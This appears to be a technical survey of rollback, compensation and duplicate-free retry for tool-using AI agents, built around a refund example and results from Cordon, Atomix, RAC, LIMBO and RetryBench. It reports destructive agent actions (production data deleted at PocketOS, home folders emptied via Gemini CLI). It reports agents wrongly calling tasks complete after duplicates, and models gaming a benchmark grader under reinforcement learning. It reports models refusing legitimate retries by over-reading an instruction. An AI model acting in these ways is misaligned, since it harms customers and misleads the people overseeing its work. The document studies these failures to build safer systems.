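Cordon may commit only if the task is valid under the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. The outside effects must also still be pending, and Cordon must still be able to undo the local writes and deletions.

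Examining the changes together can reveal problems that no single call would. For example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message for a chat channel. Each step is routine, but the message may expose the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a risky effect built in. An ordinary agent committed the effect in all 45. Programs modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only after the effect, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kind of risk that Cordon targets, so the result shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence of how many real risks it would catch. Cordon didn't lower scores on small samples of two ordinary benchmarks. When the test setup approved every risky action, waiting for approval raised the average task time from about 26 to 31 seconds.

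Chen and colleagues tested Cordon's local recovery in 15 trials. In each, an agent took a bad step, the system undid it, and a program tested whether the task could continue. Cordon passed all 15, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. Restoring files with the version-control program Git passed none and typically left 73 differences behind, because it didn't remove new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command raised Git's result to 12 out of 15.

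Cordon's outbox works better for the refund email than for the refund itself. While the refund request is in the outbox, Cordon can check its amount and destination, but the provider has no refund to query yet. The company can release the request first, verify the refund, and then release the email, but this requires two commit points for one customer request.

### Choosing what to hold and what to undo

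Holding every action would stop an agent from working whenever its next step depends on a real response. Atomix therefore holds only the actions that can't be undone. A travel agent's flight and hotel bookings go through at once, because the system can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. The confirmation email waits until the whole booking commits. If the car rental fails, Atomix cancels the bookings and discards the email.

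Atomix also waits for earlier conflicting work. It gives each task a number in order, and keeps a marker for each resource, such as a hotel reservation. The marker rises to a task's number only when no earlier task can still change that resource. In symbols, a task T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change

Here frontier(r) is the marker and e(T) is the task's number. If Atomix has to abandon a task, it labels each effect *clean* if the compensation worked, *leaked* if the effect was irreversible and had already gone out, and *unresolved* if something remains that Atomix couldn't undo. These labels would also be useful when handing the task over to a person.

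The experiments measure the effects of holding and compensation separately. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, because the task it belonged to failed or changed.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Replay from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

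Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Like Atomix, two other methods sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row of the table shows that the protection depends on a developer labelling the email as irreversible.

In a second experiment, agents did retail tasks from τ-bench while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Some faults occurred after the service had made the change but before it responded. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover or duplicate effects, replay from a checkpoint finished 16, and six other methods finished 0–7%. This experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer Atomix to replay for recovery alone, though Atomix did better than replay in the email results.

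A system should hold back the refund as well as the email, even though a later action can sometimes compensate for a refund. If both are in one Atomix transaction, the refund could go through and the email could then fail, because Atomix releases irreversible effects one after another. Atomix records this as a partial commit, and somebody still has to send the email.

### Automatic compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on undoing effects after a failure. RAC records each tool call and pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". A developer can supply the pairs, or a language model can guess them. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary. It then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it reverses the completed actions, starting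 with the latest, and tells the agent what RAC has done.

On the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, RAC succeeded in 99% of runs and an ordinary agent in 45%. A run can also count as a success if the agent gives up cleanly. RAC fully completed 99% of the tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 1% and a system that plans its recovery in advance completed 2%. RAC used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the ordinary agent.

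Reversing several actions was harder. In one task, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with the more capable GPT-5.4. Three runs per model are too few to compare the models, but they show that a recovery program can fail to reverse earlier actions.

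Two of RAC's design choices would cause problems in the refund example. RAC rolls back everything, so if the refund succeeds and the email then fails permanently, it will try to reverse a correct refund. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find an action that reverses the tool's effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless commands, such as printing text, wouldn't raise errors. But sending an email has no reversing action either, so RAC would treat it as harmless and could report a complete rollback while the customer still has the message.

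RAC also starts recovery mainly when a tool reports an error, so a false success from the provider doesn't trigger the compensation. A "not met" verdict from a read-back could trigger it instead. The harness should then check the compensation the same way, because the cancellation can also return a false success.

### How common recovery is

Research on agents that keep information between tasks rarely covers rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on these agents, mostly from 2023 to 2026. Only 27 included any way to roll back decisions that the stored information had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The 435 works include benchmarks and other surveys as well as systems, so 27 isn't a count of systems that can recover. The team deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the low number is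 probably not the result of an oversight in the search.

Recovery features are common in the software people use. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, found a documented rollback or undo feature in 34 of 38 agent harnesses and similar systems. Of the 128 public reports Hapuarachchi collected of people using various recovery features in these systems, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the run in only 1 of 15 reports. One user of the coding tool Aider lost their own unsaved work when they undid a bad edit.

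Most of the evidence comes from GitHub issues, which people usually open when something breaks, so these figures aren't failure rates. The comparison between features is more informative, since the same bias affects them all to some degree. Logs led to full recovery of the run in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, because a person could use them to find out what had happened and fix it.

None of the 38 systems could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services. A company that wants its harness to cancel a duplicate refund will probably have to write that step itself. Hapuarachchi also worked on RAC and so has an interest in this finding, but the study's compensation results don't depend on how RAC was scored.

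### Losses that a read-back can only discover

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data at the software company PocketOS. A read-back after such a deletion can confirm that the records are gone, and may prompt staff to look for a backup sooner. It can't restore them, so if no other copy exists, even a perfect postcondition can only identify what was lost. Hapuarachchi cites a smaller case in which a Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted the contents of their home folders.

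Checks before the action can prevent some of this damage. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker for an agent's shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It checks whether a command is well formed, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the given options. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. When it let the most ambiguous options through, it wrongly rejected 7.0% of the valid commands and still caught as many invalid ones. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones.

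Althoubi also tested ways for an agent to describe a change to a file. If an agent writes "replace lines 40 to 52" but someone has since added a line near the top, the edit will overwrite the wrong text. After a shift of one line, such edits silently damaged 99.1% of files. When the agent quoted the text it wanted to replace, and the program required an exact and unique match, the edit either landed in the right place or failed visibly. A more flexible program that rejected doubtful matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it made only 51% of the single edits in altered files, compared with 98% for looser matching.

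The same idea can make a refund request safer. Like a line number, a charge number alone can point to the wrong item, since ch_18 may be a real charge that belongs to a different customer. If the request must also include the order number, the harness can check that number against the provider's record before sending anything. It can also refuse a refund larger than the unrefunded part of the payment.

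These results come mostly from errors that Althoubi constructed. The test of real model output covered only 42 commands and 9 edits, all of them valid, so it doesn't show how often the program would catch a real agent's mistakes. Even with better data, the method would check only whether a command is valid, not whether anyone should run it, and the command that emptied the home folders was valid.

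To stop a valid but harmful command, the harness needs a rule about the command's consequences. In one of Cordon's tests, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to use. Cordon held the deletions, then discarded them because their number exceeded a limit. Human approval can serve the same purpose, but the results in Hapuarachchi's reports are mixed, with seven full recoveries and nine failures. Approval also no longer involves any review once someone has clicked "allow always".

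A company can also make the action reversible, so that a later check is still useful. For example, when the agent deletes customer records, the database can mark them as deleted and keep them for 30 days. The agent must not have permission to shorten that period or erase the backups. If the read-back then shows 1,200 deleted records when the task called for one, staff can restore the other 1,199.

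## Retrying after a timeout without acting twice

After a "not met" verdict, the harness may resend the refund request only if the first one can no longer take effect. This is hard to establish after a timeout, because the provider may still be processing the request even though the harness has stopped waiting.

### Three explanations for one timeout

Suppose the harness asks the provider to refund $120 on ch_81, waits 30 seconds and gives up. One of three things has happened.

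| What happened | What a query finds now | If the harness resends | If it never resends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider never carried out the request | No refund | The customer gets $120 | The customer gets nothing |
| The provider made the refund, but the reply got lost | One refund, after any visibility lag | The customer gets $240 | The customer gets $120 |
| The request is still in flight, for example in a queue | No refund | The customer gets $240 | The customer gets $120, but later |

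If a refund request times out because only the reply was lost, the harness can find the refund by querying the system of record. If the query finds no refund, the request may never have arrived or may still be processing. The harness can't tell these two cases apart, but a second request is appropriate only if the first never arrived.

None of this matters for an *idempotent* operation, such as setting ticket T-52 to "closed", which has the same result however often it runs. Sending an email isn't idempotent, and whether a repeated refund is harmless depends on the amount. Stripe's *Create a refund* explains that a company can refund part of a charge several times until nothing is left, and that a request for more than the remainder raises an error. A second refund of the full $300 on ch_81 would therefore fail harmlessly, but a second refund of $120 would go through.

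AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that it is relatively simple to act at most once or at least once. The refund needs both guarantees. If the harness never retries, it acts at most once but leaves some customers unpaid, and if it retries until it gets a confirmation, it acts at least once but pays some twice.

### Checking before each retry

The obvious improvement on blind retries is to look at the record first. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around the tool call that does this. It takes an action, a verifier that queries the postcondition, an idempotency key and a maximum number of passes, N. It works like this:

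1. Send the action with the key.
2. Read the response. If it reports success, return "success" and stop.
3. If it reports a definite failure, return "failure" and stop.
4. If it is ambiguous, as after a timeout, wait a while and run the verifier.
5. If the verdict is met, return "success" and stop.
6. If the verdict is undetermined, go back to step 2.
7. If the verdict is not met, send the action again with the same key and go back to step 2.
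8. After N passes, return "failure".

In step 2, the wrapper accepts an explicit success response without checking it, so it misses operations that a service reported as successful but only partly completed. A company can fix this by running the verifier after every response, which adds a query per action.

Step 8 is also risky. The experiments allowed one retry per operation (N = 1). With that setting, the printed algorithm resends the action and then returns "failure" without reading the second response. The code behind the experiments may differ, but anyone who copies the printed version should return "undetermined" there instead. Otherwise the agent could tell a customer that a refund failed when it actually went through.

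The key is a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. If the harness crashes and recalculates the key in the next period, the key changes and no longer prevents the first request from being repeated. Two separate refunds with identical contents in the same period would also share a key, and the service would drop the second. A random key for each intended refund avoids both problems, provided the harness saves it before sending the request.

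### How well the wrapper worked

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulation with two tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three levels of injected faults, for a total of 300 runs. At the highest level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the service had received it and a 25% chance that its effect would be invisible at first. All runs used Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite model.

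| Task | Fault level | Runs with a duplicate, no wrapper | Runs with a duplicate, wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

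Two of the six reductions are not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, although the paper's text describes the reduction as significant in every setting. Both are in the same direction as the other four, and 25 runs is a small sample.

The comparison also makes the wrapper look better than it is. The other agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking anything and to leave out idempotency keys, which is worse than what a current model does by default. Since the wrapper added both checks and keys, the 300 runs can't show how much each contributed.

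In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions. Blind retrying produced duplicates in about 42% of runs and completed the task in 58%. Checking before retrying produced duplicates in 28% and completed the task in 72%. Checking without retrying produced duplicates in 20% and completed the task in 80%, so it did at least as well as the full wrapper. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding out that the action already worked. Each retry also exposes the agent to another fault.

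With the wrapper, every run of the customer task at the highest fault level counted as a success, although a fifth of them contained a duplicate. The printed success condition requires an active customer with an activation time but doesn't check the number of messages, whereas the refund condition includes a count.

### LIMBO

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether a more careful agent could avoid all of the wrapper's remaining duplicates. The test used a benchmark called LIMBO, which simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents get ordinary office tasks, such as charging three customers and notifying the finance department. They can query the services, wait, or ask a simulated operator for help, and they finish with a report that lists any operation they are unsure about.

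A program grades each run, or episode, against a ledger of every effect that took place. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models.

The table below gives the results for the six strongest models, which Li calls frontier models. They include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What the service does | Episodes with a duplicate |
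|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Timeout | Acts at once | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | Server error 500 | Acts at once | 8% |
| Late execution | Timeout | Acts 90 seconds after the request | 56% |
| Double delivery | Success | Acts twice | 74% |

These rates apply only once the fault has occurred, so they don't mean that agents duplicate half of their actions in ordinary work.

The frontier models handled a lost reply almost perfectly because they nearly always queried the service before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of these episodes and in 47% of those with a misleading error. When the service had never acted, the agents completed the task 99% of the time, so the good results weren't due to a general reluctance to retry.

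The same check fails when the service completes a request late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. Its post timed out, so it listed the latest posts, didn't find the announcement, and posted again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the original request, which left a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as complete. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but asked the operator, who answers after 15 simulated minutes. By then the late post had appeared, and the agent produced no duplicate.

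Some agents waited before checking, but not for long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late request produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them used queries with a visibility lag and counted the lag from the timeout. A late email, for instance, goes out 90 seconds after the request and takes up to 120 seconds more to appear in the Sent folder, so an agent can't rely on the folder until 210 seconds after the request.

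With double delivery, the network or a queue passes the same request to the service twice. The agent sees an ordinary success, so it has no reason to check anything. A later check could reveal the extra post or charge but not prevent it.

### Why read-backs alone can't guarantee one refund

Li proves that more careful checking can't solve the problem of late execution. The proof compares two worlds in which the harness sends a refund request without a key and the request times out at t₀.

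- In world A, the provider never carries out the request.
- In world B, the provider carries it out at t₀ + δ.

Take any retry policy whose actions depend only on the responses and queries so far. Suppose that in world A the policy always gets the customer refunded within some time T, and let the delay δ in world B be longer than T.

1. In world A the first request does nothing, so the policy must send a second one. It does so no later than t₀ + T.
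2. In world B, the first request still hasn't taken effect at that point, because δ is longer than T. Every query so far has returned the same answer as in world A.
3. The policy has seen the same things in both worlds, so it sends the second request in world B too.
4. At t₀ + δ the provider carries out the first request. The customer has now received two refunds.

(Li states the result for δ > T + λ, where λ is the visibility lag. The shorter condition is enough, since no query can show a refund that doesn't exist yet.)

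The proof places no limit on how capable the policy is, so a better model doesn't help. Three approaches avoid the result, each by removing one of the proof's assumptions.

The first is a known limit on how long a request can stay in flight. If the provider guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after the timeout, a query after t₀ + Δ + λ shows definitively whether the request took effect. But Li notes that few services document such a limit.

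The second option is to let the agent hand doubtful cases to a person instead of always completing the refund. The agent then never duplicates a refund by itself, but if the first attempt didn't go through, the customer has to wait.

The third is a query that can see pending requests, because it can distinguish a request still in flight from one that is absent. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated a provider with such a status query and a harness that allowed a retry only after the status "absent". When the query correctly reported the first request as in flight, the harness blocked the retry and no duplicate occurred. When Retinraj made the query wrongly report "absent", the duplicates returned.

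### Why an idempotency key can

An idempotency key lets the harness retry a refund safely without knowing whether an earlier attempt went through. Li's second proof assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The harness sends the refund request with a key and resends it with the same key until it gets a confirmation.

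1. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the one still in flight and any that the network delivers twice. The service therefore makes at most one refund.
2. The harness keeps sending until the service confirms the refund, so the service makes at least one.
3. At most one and at least one together mean exactly one.

The harness doesn't need to check what happened to the first request. If that request arrives late, the service recognises the key and does nothing.

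The proof depends on the service enforcing the key even while a request is in flight. Retinraj describes a weaker service that checks only when a request arrives whether it has already completed one with the same key. The first request passes this check and waits in a queue. The retry passes the same check and takes effect. The first request then takes effect too, because the service doesn't check its key again. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the key as soon as the first request arrives.

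*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), still a draft in October 2026, proposes common rules for web services. A service should answer with code 409 if the first request is still running, and with 422 if someone reuses the key with different contents. It should also publish how long it remembers keys. The draft lists Stripe, Adyen and several other companies that already use a header with this name, while PayPal and Square support the same idea under other names. A service that doesn't support keys may ignore the header, so a developer has to check its documentation before relying on a key.

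### Waiting compared with keys

Li measured the drawbacks of the first solution. Whenever the agent tried to resend a timed-out action, the harness waited for an assumed maximum delay plus the documented lag, then queried before allowing the retry. Li tested this with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. The percentages below are the share of episodes in which every required effect happened exactly once.

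| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average episode, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

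When the delay was short and known, waiting two minutes did slightly better than using keys. When delays varied, even an hour wasn't enough, because 18% of the simulated requests took longer. The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any time limit will fail for requests that take longer than the limit.

According to the proof, keys should have reached 100%, but they fell short because of how the agents used them. In the tests where every write accepted a key, agents retried a late request with its original key 432 times without producing a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

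In LIMBO's standard setting, only billing and one social media platform accept keys. Li then changed the other services to accept a key on every write that needed one, and described the option to the agents. With no other change, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late execution and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, so they mostly needed the option rather than training or persuasion.

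### Reports, read paths and promises

In LIMBO, 1,279 episodes of the main experiment contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as complete in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Many of these reports were honest mistakes. An agent that saw an ordinary success couldn't know that the service had acted twice, and a late duplicate may have appeared after the agent had finished. A company therefore can't find duplicates by asking agents how confident they are.

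Being able to query the result also made some outcomes worse. Frontier agents duplicated 28% of the faulty writes they could check with an up-to-date query, and 31% of those they could check only with a delayed one. On a platform with no such query, they duplicated 13% of faulty posts and asked the operator in 87% of cases because they couldn't check. When agents had a query, they relied on it, even though it couldn't show a request that was still being processed.

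The query is still worth keeping because it solves the problem of lost replies. The 13% also comes from one simulated platform and an operator who always gave the right answer. But a tool's description should explain what an empty result doesn't rule out. When Li deleted the statements about lag from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate on a sample of episodes rose from 22% to 34%.

A third finding concerns a safety layer that Li calls the guard, which attaches keys where a service accepts them and queries before identical retries. When an outcome is unknown, the guard tells the model so and adds that it will check before any retry. With late execution, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 12% of episodes without the guard and 3% with it. It retried more often instead, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard's query couldn't detect requests in flight any better than the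 model's own. A harness can avoid this effect by adding keys without telling the model, or by telling it that the outcome is unknown without saying it will check.

### How wording changes a retry

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, examined a single decision after a timeout. They count a retry as justified in two situations:

admit(retry) = protected(key) ∨ for every w in W: ended(w) ∧ no effect(w)

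A retry is justified if the idempotency key guarantees that it can't create a second effect, or if what the agent has seen is enough to establish that the first request has ended without any effect. An agent that retries when neither condition holds may still avoid a duplicate by luck, so Liu and colleagues score the decision separately from its result.

In the main test, the agent learned that a request had timed out and that a query had found nothing. The prompt included the original request's key and a note that the service would merge any request with the same key. Some versions of the prompt also included a second key, which was useless for this request. Those versions differed only in how they described the second key.

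| Description of the useless key | GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the right key | Retried with the useless key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

The pattern held with new phrasings. Luna used the right key in 113 of 120 decisions when the prompt described the other key as a neutral string, but in 27 of 120 when the prompt described it as some kind of recovery key. The wording of the warning also made a difference. Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40 decisions with "not suggested for use", but in 25 of 40 with "not an endorsement".

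Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, used the right key every time in the main test, so a stronger model may be enough to avoid this mistake. The test covered four software tasks with phrases chosen by the researchers, and it doesn't show how often a real agent would see a stray key. The harness can rule out the mistake by choosing the key itself. If the model writes a different key on a retry, the harness replaces it with the saved key.

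A task's wording can also make an agent too cautious about retrying. In Retinraj's simulation, the task called for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment. When the first request had never taken effect, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna completed the task in only 39 of 576 episodes, apparently because they took "exactly one" as a ban on trying twice. They completed all 576 after Retinraj added instructions for checking and retrying, along with an explanation that "exactly one" meant the final effect, not the number of tool calls. In a further test, the explanation alone raised completions from 10 to 276 out of 288.

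Li's tasks also ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Removing that sentence raised duplicates from 12% to 22% for faults that a query could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models. A refund agent's instructions can combine the two lessons: "The customer must receive exactly one refund. You may send the request again with the same key."

### The model, the harness or the service

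Li estimated how much each factor contributed to the explainable variation in duplicates. For faults that an immediate query can resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53% and the service's rules for 30%. For late execution and double delivery, the service's rules accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. Three commercial harnesses gave almost the same results as a minimal one.

A better model can therefore help with lost replies, but it does little about late or doubled requests. When requests were executed late, the best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, still produced a duplicate in 25% of episodes. It can flag a doubtful case for help, but it can't complete the refund safely without support from the service.

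Changing what a harness does can have a large effect, even though the commercial harnesses differed little. None of them did anything special about duplicates, so they had little reason to differ. When Li made a harness retry timed-out calls automatically, without keys and without telling the model, the share of episodes with exactly one of each effect fell from 72% to 50%. Attaching keys to every write raised the share to 99%, but only with services that accepted them. In the standard setting, even a program with access to the outcome of every pending request reached only 87%, because it couldn't stop services that didn't accept keys from acting twice on a duplicated request.

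Protection against duplicate requests is strongest in the service itself, because only the service can refuse the second copy. A company that uses someone else's service can't add this protection by keeping better records. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what a recovery program needs to know about each service. For a refund, the main questions the company can ask before it connects an agent are how long the provider stores a key, whether a query covers past attempts or only the current state, how late an accepted request can take effect, and whether a response is final.

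Zhu and colleagues also offer some evidence for letting an ordinary program choose the next step. They gave two models the same facts about half-finished tasks, with and without a planning program's recommendation. With the recommendation, the models completed 30 of 58 cases in a way the available evidence supported, compared with 9 without it. A separate check blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, so the advice improved completion rather than safety. In another set of 37 cases, the planner completed 28 without a language model, and so did three simpler programs. The program may therefore not need to be sophisticated.

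The protocol between the harness and the service can make it harder to retry safely. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision no longer lets a client resume a response after the connection breaks. The client must send the request again with a new request ID, so the ID can't serve as an idempotency key, and a refund tool needs a separate field for one. An optional extension lets the client check the status of a long-running task, which helps if the status covers the payment itself. Li recommends that the protocol define a standard key field, a query for every write, and documented limits on lag and time in flight.

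### Retrying the refund with a key

Stripe's documentation shows how this works with a real provider. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the older version of its interface, v1, saves the first response for each key and returns it again for every repeat. A repeat with different contents produces an error. In the newer v2, a repeat can instead finish work that failed partway. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives the rules for retrying. For the refund under v1, they lead to this procedure:

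1. Before the first request, the harness generates a random key and saves it with the ticket, the charge, the amount and the time.
2. It sends the refund request with the key.
3. After a timeout, it resends the same request with the same key, with longer and longer pauses.
4. If the answer is 409 because the first request is still running, it waits and resends with the same key.
5. If the answer is 500, it stops resending and looks for the refund. The refund may exist despite the error, and under v1 a repeat would only return the saved error.
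6. If the outcome is still unknown 24 hours after the first request, nobody resends it with either the old key or a new one. Staff look for the refund in Stripe's records and contact Stripe if they can't settle the matter.

The 24-hour limit matters because Stripe may delete a key after that time, and a retry with the old key would then start a new refund. Li's second proof doesn't cover step 5 because it assumes that the harness eventually gets a confirmation. The key still prevents a second refund in that step, but the harness needs a read-back to find out whether the original refund went through.

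Stripe's libraries can generate keys and retry automatically, which is safer than the hidden retries in Li's test. But if the agent calls the refund tool a second time, or the harness restarts, the library may generate a new key for the same refund. Saving the key in step 1 prevents that.

The case usually goes to a person at the refund condition's ten-minute deadline, long before the 24 hours are up. The handover should include the key and the time of the first request. If a colleague sees no refund and issues one by hand in the provider's dashboard, that refund bypasses the key, and the customer may still get $240.

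The other two actions need different treatment. If the email service doesn't accept keys, the company has to risk either sending the email twice or not sending it at all. A second copy of "We've issued a refund of $120" is a small nuisance, although the customer might think there were two refunds. The harness can therefore wait out the lag, check the Sent folder and resend the email if it isn't there. For a message that starts a legal deadline, the harness should ask a person instead. Closing the ticket is idempotent, but a colleague may have reopened T-52 since the first attempt, and a late or repeated request would close it again. Making the request conditional on the ticket's version number prevents this.

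## Testing the checks and deciding where to use them

Everything the harness does after an action depends on the check's verdict, and the check can be wrong. It can pass a bad result (a *missed failure*), which leaves a customer without $120, or fail a good one (a *false alarm*), which sends someone to repair a refund that was fine.

### Three tests for a condition

An engineer can test a postcondition before using it on real customers:

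1. It must be false on the baseline, before anyone has acted.
2. It must be true after a correct run.
3. It must be false after runs that the engineer has deliberately damaged.

The first test catches conditions that are true whatever the agent does, such as "a refund exists". It applies to the condition as a whole, since individual clauses may already be true before the agent acts. A preservation clause, such as "T-52 is still open", must be true before the agent acts.

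Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, use the first two tests to screen practice tasks for agents that work on a command line. A model generates each task, complete with a starting environment, a reference solution and a verifier. The team keeps the task only if

B(E) ∧ ¬ν(e₀) ∧ (e₁ ≠ ⊥) ∧ ν(e₁)

Testing a verifier requires an environment that builds without errors and a reference solution that runs successfully. The verifier must reject the environment's state before any work is done and accept its state after the solution has run.

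*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training data for tool-using agents, also uses the first test. It replaces any goal that the starting data already satisfy, so an agent can succeed only by changing something. A company can't replace a customer's request, but its harness can still evaluate the condition on every baseline. If T-52 is already closed when the agent reaches that step, a later "met" is no evidence that the agent did anything. The refund condition avoids this problem because it compares two totals and requires a rise of $120.

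FACET's formula has no counterpart to the third test, so a loose condition can satisfy it. For example, "Ch_81 has at least one refund" is false on the baseline and true after the correct refund, but it is also true after a refund of $210 or two refunds of $120. Another weakness of FACET as a template for live checks is that the model writing the verifier sees the state produced by the reference solution, so a mistake in the solution can end up in the definition of success.

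If the provider offers a test account, the engineer can use it for the third test to refund the wrong charge, refund twice or close the ticket early. To see whether the damaged runs cover enough cases, the engineer can delete one clause of the check at a time and rerun the check on all of them. If every damaged run still fails, either the clause is redundant or the set lacks the case the clause is meant to catch.

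The five faults used earlier to compare the weak and full refund conditions are too few to test each clause separately, because if any one clause is removed, the others still catch all five. Testing the total clause requires a case in which a colleague adds an unlabelled refund to the agent's own. Testing the count clause requires a case in which the agent does nothing and a colleague refunds $120 by hand. The total is then right, and the clauses on object and values have no labelled refund to examine, so only the count clause can catch the fault.

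Editing a saved copy of the provider's records is quicker than staging a fault, but it tests only the comparison. A wrong filter or a missing permission shows up only when the checker queries a real service. The engineer should also break the query, for instance by using an expired key, and check that the verdict is "undetermined".

A check that catches 20 out of 20 damaged runs could still be missing about one in seven, since a check with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%). Catching 59 out of 59 gives 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than one in 20, but only for the kinds of damage tested.

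Agents can cause damage that the engineer didn't think to test for. Shepard and Salimans (2026) present *AutomationBench*, a benchmark of office tasks from the automation company Zapier that grades only the final data in simulated business applications. They trained models against the grader with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, and strengthened the grader after the runs exposed some common ways to game it. The benchmark also has negative assertions, which fail an agent that emails the whole company to be sure of reaching the right person.

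### When the right outcome is no change

In a 2025 review of agent benchmarks, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent that did nothing could pass some tasks in τ-bench. This can happen when the correct response is to refuse. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged, and an agent that crashes on its first step also leaves it unchanged.

A condition that is met when the agent does nothing inflates scores in a benchmark and, in a company, hides customers who never got an answer. For example, if a tenth of refund requests should be refused and the agent is down for a day, a check of the payment record alone would count a tenth of that day's cases as successes.

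No clause about the payment record can fix this, so the agent has to record the refusal somewhere else. Shepard and Salimans require every task in their benchmark to change at least one record, and an agent that makes a judgment must store it, for example by updating a status field or routing the case to a queue. A refund agent that turns down a request could set the ticket to "declined" with a reason code. The postcondition would then be that the refunded total hasn't changed, the ticket has the right code, and one message has gone to the customer.

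### A hotel booking as a test case

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test system that combines most of these ideas. In its main example, a traveller asks a support agent for a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, as the traveller discovers at check-in.

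The test for this task starts from known records, with an empty request field and an open support ticket. A second language model plays the traveller and gives the booking reference and the details of the preference only when the agent asks. The agent can change records only through the test's tools. Each attempt gets its own new tool servers with the same initial data, and the system shuts them down afterwards even if the run fails, so records from one attempt can't carry over to the next.

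At the end, the harness collects the records through a separate function that the agent can't see. It compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one, in which the booking contains the preference and the ticket is solved. This strict closed-world check catches any stray change, but it can't distinguish a harmful difference from a harmless one, such as a preference worded slightly differently.

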